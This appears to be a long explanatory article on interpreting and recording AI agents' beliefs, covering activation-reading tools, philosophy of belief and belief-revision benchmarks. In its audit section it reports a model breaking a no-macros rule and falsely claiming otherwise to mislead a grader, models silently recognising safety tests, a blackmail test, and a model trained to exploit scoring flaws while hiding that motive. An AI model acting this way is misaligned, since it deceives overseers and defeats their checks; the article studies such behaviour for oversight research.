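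This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a certain point in a text, and began by training both models on the resulting summaries. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, so the method doesn't fully avoid the problem of a reader that learns what people expect. The method does seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly.

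#### What the audits found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained a plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which a foreign-language prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

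In another case, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before seeing the calculator's result and used that instead. A separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this account.

A more worrying case came from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. An overseer would want to find this sort of gap between a model's written account and its internal state.

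The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised safety tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives figures of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations. Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, shifted the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. The measured awareness generally changed as expected. But they warn against treating the measure as the model's degree of belief that it is being tested. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because they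 had sampled only fifty points in each long response.

They also had an AI auditor investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide this motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in only 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the motive behind them, so an overseer who reads only one layer shouldn't conclude that a belief is absent because no description mentions it.

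#### Editing the descriptions

To test whether the descriptions captured something the model uses, the researchers edited them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line indicated that it would rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from both versions, took the difference, and added it to the model's own activations:

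Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

If the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

This edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the model's instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose. They also report that the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and that they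 could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state influences the choice but question whether it is a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way. They object similarly to the findings about safety tests, where the measured state might track artificial wording instead of a belief about being tested. The first objection may not matter much to an overseer, because a state that controls the decision is worth recording even if a philosopher would hesitate to call it a belief. The second is more serious because, if it is correct, the record would give the wrong cause.

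#### False claims

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For the couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims recurred more often in descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. They judged whether claims were true by comparing the descriptions with the text, but claims about what the model was thinking cannot be checked this way.

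Šekrst and Geld attribute the problem to the objective. A description succeeds if it enables the reconstructor to identify the right activations, whether or not it accurately describes what they represent. For the server agent, the phrase "worried about the weekend" might help the reconstructor because requests made on Fridays produce distinctive activations, even if the agent had no such worry and the weekend played no part in the decision.

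Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer direct questions about activations, are no more reliable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers were often vague, or confidently false when the researchers pressed for details. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text.

A continuous thought log would also take too much computation for now. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every set of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

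### Work since May 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less compute and produces a list of single words instead of a description. For each word, the researchers calculate which change in the activations would make the model more likely to say it, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They can then rank the words that the current activations make more likely.

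Changing the patterns behind these words changes what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens before Claude answered 8, and when researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed all its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the words "fake" and "fictional" in its lens and never threatened blackmail, but it sometimes did when researchers switched off these and related patterns.

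But a list of words is open to Chalmers's objection that concepts are not enough. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. They tested whether the part of the activations visible to the lens indicates who does what to whom. In three models, an ordinary probe recovered this almost perfectly from the full activations, but it did worse on the part visible to the lens than on a random part of the same size. An overseer who saw "database", "old", "test" and "live" in the server agent's lens readout would not know which server had the old database.

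Other researchers have tried to improve the autoencoders. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to the difference between a model and a retrained copy. This recovered a secret word from most copies trained to conceal one, but other methods were better at detecting harmful changes in behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions more accurate by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers and rewarding true claims during a short final phase of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged.

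Bazzani and Mossing also found good evidence that the method can reveal information that a model holds but can't give in its answers. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify an essay author's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

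The results were less encouraging for explaining decisions. Bazzani and Mossing showed the model thirty questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had misled it. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description whether it had. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 steps of the autoencoder's training but not afterward, and none of the changes to the method helped. On some other tests, longer training made the descriptions less useful even as the reconstructions improved. One possible reason is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

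Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour, such as coding mistakes, then edited the prompts and measured how often each behaviour still occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant feature of the prompt, but almost never a causal link between them.

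Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simpler than the ones auditors investigate, and that the tools may still detect states such as an intention to conceal. But a claim about what a model believed often implies that the model would have acted differently without the belief, and they treat the tools' output as only suggestive evidence of that. If a description of the server agent's activations mentioned both the failed test and that it was Friday, the overseer would still have to submit the same request on a Thursday to tell which of the two caused the decision.

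## The case that there may be no determinate beliefs to record

Anyone who builds a probe or a thought log assumes that the agent has definite beliefs to find. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects that incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may fit an agent equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The objection comes from an older argument about people. If nothing else settles which set the agent has, a better probe or log won't help.

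### From translation to belief

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other. Asking further questions doesn't settle which, because the linguist has to translate those too and can keep either reading by adjusting the translation of other words. Quine concluded that no expression has a uniquely correct translation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

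His student Donald Davidson applied the argument to beliefs. An interpreter may know only that a speaker holds a certain sentence true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the resulting circle, in which the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the sentence means, and needs the meaning to work out the belief. Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady by assuming that speakers are mostly right about the world. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he also thought it made no sense to ascribe a single belief except against a background of very many others. The evidence therefore bears on whole sets of beliefs, and an interpreter can offset a change to one belief by changing another. Davidson accepted that rival interpretations would remain.

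He also compared interpretation to measurement, and *Measuring the Mental* explains that he used this comparison to extend Quine's thesis from meanings to all mental states. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both numbers are equally correct. For an overseer, indeterminacy is as harmless as this comparison suggests only if the rival logs would lead them to do the same thing.

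### Two logs for one agent

Suppose the server agent compares expected costs. Going ahead costs L points if the upgrade fails. Postponing costs 3 points if the upgrade would have worked, because the company spends a weekend without the new software. The other outcomes cost nothing. If p is the agent's credence that the upgrade will fail, it should postpone when

p × L > (1 − p) × 3, or equivalently p/(1 − p) × L > 3.

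The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of failure. One log records a credence of 0.5 and a cost of 9 for the agent, and another records a credence of 0.1 and a cost of 81. The odds are 1 and 1/9, so the left side equals 9 in both cases, and we would predict from either log that the agent will postpone.

Further evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the agent watches trial runs on another machine, and a successful trial is twice as likely if the live upgrade will work as if it will fail. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, each success halves the odds of failure, whatever they were before.

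| | Log with likely failure | Log with costly failure | Odds × cost in both | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | credence 0.50, cost 9 | credence 0.10, cost 81 | 9 | postpone |
| After one successful trial | credence 0.33, cost 9 | credence 0.05, cost 81 | 4.5 | postpone |
| After two successful trials | credence 0.20, cost 9 | credence 0.03, cost 81 | 2.25 | upgrade |

An overseer would respond differently to the two logs. If such upgrades really do fail one time in ten and a failure costs 9, the agent was wrong to postpone on Friday. According to one log, it had a false belief, which better evidence could correct. According to the other, it had a distorted goal, which might call for retraining and would be a reason to distrust its other decisions.

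A different kind of decision would not settle which log is correct. Suppose the agent can bet on failure, gaining 2 points if the upgrade fails and losing 1 if it works. It should take the bet if the odds of failure are 1 to 1 and decline if they are 1 to 9. But a sceptic can add to the log with the lower credence that the agent values everything, including winnings, nine times as much if the upgrade fails. Both logs then predict that it will take the bet.

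Most people would reject that log because the preference is so peculiar. Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, points out more generally that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He concludes that interpreters need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. The argument against thought logs leads to a similar choice between justifying strict constraints of this sort and giving up the view that an agent's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of it. But strict constraints are a problem for an overseer because they rule out peculiar preferences by assumption, and training might have produced one.

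The other option is to look inside the system. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence, but Chalmers prefers the philosopher David Lewis's version of the project, in which the interpreter has all the physical facts. For an AI system, these would include every step of its computation. If the server agent's network computed the odds and the cost separately, researchers could find each quantity and change it on its own. But a network trained only to choose well might compute just their product. Its activations would then give no reason to prefer either log, and there might be no fact about how likely the agent thought a failure was. We can't tell from the philosophical argument which kind of network the agent has.

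### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede raise a narrower doubt, about whether researchers can distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. If a state makes the server agent act as if A1 were true, the agent might believe that the servers match, or it might only accept this as good enough to act on. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false could respond to either attitude, and Friedman and Duede think that even designing a dataset to separate the two would be a research project.

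Whether the agent believes A1 or merely accepts it matters when an overseer tells it to stop relying on A1 without offering any evidence against it. The instruction is a good reason to stop accepting A1, but not a reason to stop believing it. An agent that believes A1 might therefore delete it from the record and still act on it elsewhere, for instance by copying settings from the test server to the live one. If the record instead lists A1 as a belief when the agent accepted it only for a minor job, an overseer will wrongly expect the agent to rely on it when the payroll is at risk.

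Friedman and Duede propose a test that varies the stakes and the evidence. Varying the stakes alone won't work, because an agent with a steady credence of 0.7 in A1 would also rely on it in a low-stakes decision and refuse to in a high-stakes one. Researchers would have to observe choices at many levels of risk and check whether a single credence fits them all.

Beliefs may also vary with context. Some philosophers think that people's beliefs are fragmented, and that different situations bring out different fragments. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked language models about issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, then observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. A record made at the start of a long job could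 therefore be out of date even if no belief in it had been explicitly withdrawn. It is also unclear whose beliefs the record should list. Wilder asks whether the believer is the model itself, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model with its entire conversation.

For these reasons, Friedman and Duede would first study behaviour across many settings and then use instruments inside the network. Researchers could vary the model's training, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it sees. The argument comes from neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues made it using the example of weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied these fish with signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such broad signals were mainly communication and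 that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede also want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. To check whether the server agent postpones because of the failed test, an overseer could repeat the request on a Friday after a successful test, with the engineer present. An agent with the Friday habit would postpone even then.

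This approach gives up generality, since good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. Friedman and Duede accept this limit and think slow progress is appropriate given the stakes. Behaviour alone is also not enough to choose between the two logs in the table. Friedman and Duede largely avoid that problem by asking whether people can predict and trust a system, without first deciding what it believes.

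### What the replies establish

The best evidence that language models have definite internal representations comes from studies of their activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training. They argue that language models have internal states that meet all five.

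In the Othello experiment, for example, probes misread only 1.7% of the squares. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained on games that began with three of them played equally well after the fourth, so it hadn't simply memorised games. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences that a hidden process had generated. The arrangement of the activations matched the theoretical prediction for optimal belief states, the kind of summary Kaelbling and colleagues had described for robots. This is some evidence against the worry that a network might compute only the product of how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. However, these networks learned to predict sequences, so they had no good or bad outcomes to weigh, and an agent trained to act might be different.

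Goldstein and Levinstein don't think representations are enough for belief. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have these. Coding agents are evidence that models do. They divide a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session without memory, and training may leave them with a patchwork of competing tendencies. A lasting belief record would help with the missing memory but not with the competing tendencies.

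Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single agent might have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. A log based on the first reply could record a statement as sincere when a log based on the second would record the same statement as a lie.

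Chalmers describes generalised attitudes, which are less demanding than beliefs because a system can have them without a mind. He expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories over time. If a model's answer to a question changes with the prompt, he would say the model lacks a stable belief about it, much as some people are in between believing and not believing something.

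This answers the objection that machines have no minds, but underdetermination can affect even a thermostat. We can explain why it turns the heating on by saying that it represents the room as 60 degrees and has a target of 70, or that it represents the room as 65 and has a target of 75. A thermometer lets us choose between them, because it shows that the room is at 60 when the thermostat is in this state. Researchers could try the same with the server agent by finding a pattern that seems to encode the risk of failure and checking how often upgrades fail when the pattern has a given strength. If upgrades fail one time in ten, the researchers would log a credence of 0.1. But this assumes that the agent's probabilities are roughly right, just as Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are. If the agent overestimates the risk, its false belief won't appear in the log, and its goals will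 look distorted instead.

### Rebuilding an explanation for its reader

For practical reasons, some designers of expert systems (programs that apply specialist knowledge) allowed explanations to differ from the program's actual reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, observed that a trace of a program's steps suited the engineers who maintained it better than the people who used it. An effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and bring in knowledge from outside it. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, adds that if a program's method is too complicated for its user, the explanation can substitute one that is easier to understand. He compares this to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as textbooks.

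Wick and Thompson's program let designers choose how closely an explanation followed the trace, but RIETO, the tool described in Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993), ignored the trace altogether. It explained plans for shaping metal on a lathe. When a user asked why a cutting tool had an insert of size 15, RIETO searched its knowledge base and returned the explanation that square inserts of this size suited cuts with a medium chip section. When the user asked for the source, it gave the title of a textbook. If a user suggested an alternative, it collected the arguments on both sides and could report that the user's choice was better.

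Kühn and Birk ask whether such explanations deceive people. They accept that the objection holds for developers, who need to know how the program reached its result. But users mainly need to know whether the plan is good, and they argue that independent arguments help users more than a trace biased towards the program's own answer. Their argument is reasonable for a lathe plan, which an engineer can judge on its merits.

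The server agent's overseer is closer to a developer. A tool like RIETO would cite B1 and B2 and correctly report that postponing was sensible, but it would leave out the Friday habit. Underdetermination doesn't excuse this omission, because there is a fact about whether the agent would have postponed the same request on a Thursday, even if there is none about what it believed.

### Holding the system to its record

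A record can also serve as a commitment. Designers had defined the meaning of messages between software agents by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody could verify from outside. In *Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1998) proposed defining it by public commitments instead. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) gives the example of banks that settle a trade. Settling the trade means discharging the commitments that arise from it, which others can check without access to the internal states of the banks' software.

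By entering A1, the server agent would commit itself to reporting any evidence against A1, and to reconsidering D if B1 and B2 both lost their support. An overseer could check whether the agent kept these commitments without having to decide what the agent believed. This approach suits assumptions particularly well, because accepting a statement is largely a matter of how one acts.

Friedman and Duede discuss a related view of people, called mindshaping. When we attribute a belief to someone, we are partly setting expectations about how they should act, which they tend to meet. Writing down a commitment doesn't make an agent keep it, but Friedman and Duede are open to treating language models in the same way if behavioural tests show that models can take on such norms.

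Commitments also reduce flexibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that individuals are normally free to reconsider a past decision unless, for example, someone has relied on it, whereas courts give past decisions special weight. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, warns that a judge absorbed in one case may state reasons that suit it but work less well in later ones. Similarly, the server agent might write on Friday that it will never upgrade while the engineer is away, and that rule would do harm if an urgent security fix arrived the next weekend. The agent therefore needs a way to withdraw a commitment, and the overseer needs to see when it does. Otherwise, the agent could escape any commitment that became inconvenient.

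A commitment also doesn't explain the decision that preceded it, and an agent that habitually postpones upgrades on Fridays could still give a new reason every week. The overseer can make this harder by asking in advance what would be enough for the agent to go ahead. Suppose the agent says it will upgrade after a successful test on a matching server, with the engineer on site. If it then postpones on a Friday when both conditions are met, it has broken its commitment, regardless of what it believed.

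## Do language models revise the right conclusions when an assumption is withdrawn?

When the overseer removes A1 from the server agent's record, B1 should go too, but D should stay because the engineer is still away. If a language model reliably gets both right, an agent can maintain its own record by rewriting its notes. If not, a separate program has to follow the stored links, as Doyle's does.

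### Adding a premise

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested about thirty models on an early version of the problem. Their dataset, Belief-R, adds premises instead of withdrawing them. In one example, the model is told that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one, so it should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises. One is that she will study late if the library stays open. Most people treat this as an extra condition and answer that she may or may not study late. The other is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. Most people keep the original conclusion in this case, since the textbooks are another reason to study.

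The main score averages a model's accuracy on cases where the conclusion should change and cases where it should stay. The best models scored about 50%, the same as a model would get by always answering "may or may not". Models that did well on one kind of case usually did badly on the other, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference. However, the correct answers come from human annotators' judgement. In strict logic, the premise about the library doesn't weaken the original conclusion, so a model that kept that conclusion reasoned validly but was marked wrong.

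### Withdrawing a reason

Some later tests also remove premises, such as ReviseQA, which He and colleagues used for their verifier, and *DeltaLogic* (2026). But Park and colleagues point out that both remove support only where the answer should change. A model that dropped its conclusion after every withdrawal would do well on those cases but would wrongly drop D.

Park and colleagues built pairs of cases in which withdrawing an assumption should change the answer in one case but not in the other. Their simplest task has three candidates with scores, one of whom has priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is still B, now because B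 has the highest score. In the paired case, A and B swap scores, so the correct answer changes to A after the withdrawal. The model's input for the second answer includes the whole conversation, with the withdrawn statement and its own first answer.

Three existing datasets were adapted in the same way. In bAbI, the model uses a list of a person's movements to say where they are, and the user withdraws one of the reports. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. ProofWriter is most like the postponed upgrade, because some of its conclusions can be derived in more than one way. For instance, if Anne is quiet when she is blue and also when she is kind, and she is both, then she is still quiet after the user withdraws "Anne is blue".

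The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion weights.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should stay, with brief reasoning | Answer should change | Answer should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
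| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The candidate task gives the clearest evidence, because the models made almost no mistakes on it before the withdrawal. On ProofWriter, they got only about half the questions right even before the withdrawal, so much of the later error may be ordinary difficulty with logic. In FOLIO, every answer that should change becomes "unknown", so a model can score well on those cases by answering "unknown" after any withdrawal. Qwen3-14B came close to doing this, as it was right in 99.2% of the cases where the answer should change and 31.6% of those where it should stay the same.

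Individual models often scored far from the average of 46.7%. On the candidate task, two OLMo models kept the right answer less than 1% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-14B, at 17.1%, did worse than the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 29.2%. Qwen3-14B kept the right answer 97.5% of the time when it could write a short explanation first, so it evidently could compare three scores but did not do so reliably when it had to answer immediately.

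### Losing the conclusion with the reason

The explanations suggest that the models discard more than the user withdrew. In one case, the user withdrew the priority of candidate S, who had the highest score, 837. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both said the choice now depended on the scores, but then chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They had dropped S from the comparison along with S's priority. The server agent would make the same mistake if it gave up D just because one of the arguments for D had failed.

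Models also made a different error on ProofWriter. When nothing supported a statement any longer, Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that it could not derive the statement, but answered "false" instead of "unknown". The server agent would make the same error if it concluded that the upgrade will succeed because it no longer had a reason to expect a failure. An overseer might find this more alarming than an unnecessary delay. Both diagnoses rely on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but the answers are wrong either way.

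Telling the models how to handle withdrawn evidence helped only a little. Park and colleagues instructed them to set it aside, judge from what was left, and keep the earlier answer if it still had support. Across five models and the four tasks, these instructions raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same. General advice to read carefully and be accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

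Training had a much larger effect. After training on the correct answers for one task, the same five models improved by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points on new cases of that task where the answer should stay. On the candidate task, all five then kept the right candidate at least 98.8% of the time. But training on that task raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, so the models seem to have learned mostly how to handle the task they were trained on. A company that trained its agent to revise beliefs about servers couldn't assume that the agent would also correctly revise those about engineers' calendars.

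### Revising beliefs over many turns

A running record has to stay correct through many updates, including some that should not change it. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with BeliefTrack, a benchmark with two small artificial worlds. Each world has a fixed list of hypotheses, and after every turn the model must list exactly the ones that fit the evidence so far. A program works out the correct list, so nobody has to judge the answers.

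In Rule Discovery, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers, and each piece of evidence is a triple marked "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule. Suppose the candidate rules are that the numbers are in ascending order, that their sum is greater than 10, and that they span at most 5. If the triple (3, 8, 1) is marked "no", the model should cross out the sum rule, which the triple satisfies, and keep the other two, which it doesn't. If the host later corrects the mark to "yes", the model has to restore the sum rule and cross out the other two. In Circuit Diagnosis, the hypotheses are faults, such as a dead battery or a broken resistor, and the evidence is a set of instrument readings.

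Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure. A model fails to "stay" if its list becomes wrong after evidence that adds nothing new, and fails to "update" if it doesn't produce the right list after a correction. It fails to "isolate" if it gets a case right without irrelevant remarks but wrong with them, for example when someone confidently names an incorrect hypothesis. They ran each case three times and counted a failure if any run went wrong.

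The table gives failure rates in per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, the stronger of the two models studied in detail. The smaller and older Qwen2.5-7B failed at least 97% of the time on every measure before training.

| World and failure | Unaided | With instructions | Trained on the same world | Trained on the other world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule Discovery: stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rule Discovery: update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
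| Rule Discovery: isolate | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuit Diagnosis: stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Circuit Diagnosis: update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Circuit Diagnosis: isolate | 95.4 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 34.9 |

The instructions told the model to keep a current set of valid evidence, re-examine every hypothesis each turn, and restore those that a correction had made possible again. A truth maintenance system does much the same, but Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse on four of the six measures when given these instructions. They helped Qwen2.5-7B more, though it still failed in most of the tests.

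The training rewarded the overlap between the model's list Ŝ and the correct list S*:

R = |Ŝ ∩ S*| ÷ |Ŝ ∪ S*|

A model that lists two rules when only one fits scores 1/2. Training reduced failures by 70.9%, averaged over both models, both worlds and both kinds of training. It also helped models ignore irrelevant remarks, although the training examples contained none. The skill carried over between worlds better than in Park and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because both worlds require the same procedure of checking a list of hypotheses against the evidence. Real work seldom provides a complete list of hypotheses or a program that can grade the answers.

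To diagnose the failures, Xu and colleagues stopped conversations at various points and asked the model to rank all the hypotheses. In failed cases, a correct hypothesis often fell in the ranking even though the evidence hadn't changed, or stayed low after a correction should have restored it. Sometimes the model ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it off its written list, which is a problem for anyone relying on the list as a record. However, the ranking is also text the model writes, not a direct reading of its internal state.

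They also measured the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations and added it to the untrained model's. This cut failures by 46.1% on average, which suggests that the failures depend partly on something inside the network that researchers can alter. The effect was much stronger in Rule Discovery, the task they had used to derive the change and choose its strength. In Circuit Diagnosis, the same change reduced failures by 13–24%.

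### Results from newer models

Most of these models were small or old by late 2026, but Xu and colleagues ran a short trial with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus on 135 Rule Discovery cases with irrelevant remarks. The models' error rates were 20.0%, 31.9% and 46.7%, respectively.

Results from November 2026 are much better. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 120 artificial office tasks, such as choosing suppliers and scheduling jobs. Each task had explicit rules and about fifteen connected decisions, and the facts changed four times. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right. The table gives the percentage of correct plans after the changes.

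| What the model worked from | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| All current facts and its previous plan | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Its own running summary | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| Links that a model had extracted | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| Correct links supplied by the researcher | 100.0 | 98.0 |

The first two methods had the model work out every decision again after each change. In the other two, a program followed the links to find the decisions that might be affected, and the model reconsidered only those. Sol could maintain an accurate record by itself, at least for tasks of this size with clear rules, but Luna's summaries left out information that Luna needed.

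The extracted links failed because the model that extracted them saw only the records the agent had read while making its first plan. If supplier A was suitable, the agent might never have looked at B or C, so when A later became unsuitable, the links didn't lead to an alternative. The server agent's record could have the same gap. If the agent decided to postpone before it opened the engineer's calendar, the record would link D to B1 alone. Withdrawing A1 would then remove D, even though the calendar contained a good reason to keep it.

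Giving the extracting model a list of the available records, without their contents, fixed the problem for Sol, which got every plan right in 60 new tasks. Luna reached only 84.8%. When Retinraj deleted about 30% of the links in a smaller trial, neither model produced a correct plan. For Sol, following links in the improved version cost only 4% less than reworking the whole plan, because the extraction also costs money.

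Sol's perfect score doesn't show that it would pass Park and colleagues' test. Retinraj's program replaced the old facts with the new ones, whereas Park and colleagues left the withdrawn statement in the conversation and told the model to disregard it. Sol may have done better because it is a stronger model or because its input no longer contained the old facts.

Long conversations are harder, because the model has to notice that a change matters. In *MEME* (2026), a user might mention that they will switch to a certain medicine if they develop high blood pressure, then report in a later session that they have it. When asked which medicine the user takes, six memory systems built on GPT-4.1-mini gave the new one in only 3% of such cases on average. When a change made an old fact uncertain without determining a new one, they recognised this 2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the whole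 transcript, scored 5% on the first kind of question and 34% on the second. These models mostly kept outdated conclusions, whereas Park and colleagues' models gave up sound ones. Models may revise too much when an assumption is explicitly withdrawn, but not at all when a change is only mentioned in passing.

Claude Opus 4.7 with a plain text file for its notes did best, scoring 32% and 60% on the two kinds of question. This setup was tested on 20 conversations and cost about 23 times as much as usual. The model had begun to store justifications: when it wrote down a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When something changed, it searched for those notes and updated the dependent facts. The same model gained almost nothing in memory systems that broke its notes into separate facts, because this removed the wording that connected them.

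### Dividing the work

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which divides the job between a language model and a program. The model proposes links between beliefs, then checks whether the second belief in each link would still hold without the first. It labels the link strict if the second belief would no longer hold, and weak if that belief would become doubtful or has other support. After a withdrawal, the program rejects a belief only if a strict link has failed and no independent support remains, so it would not reject D if B1 were withdrawn.

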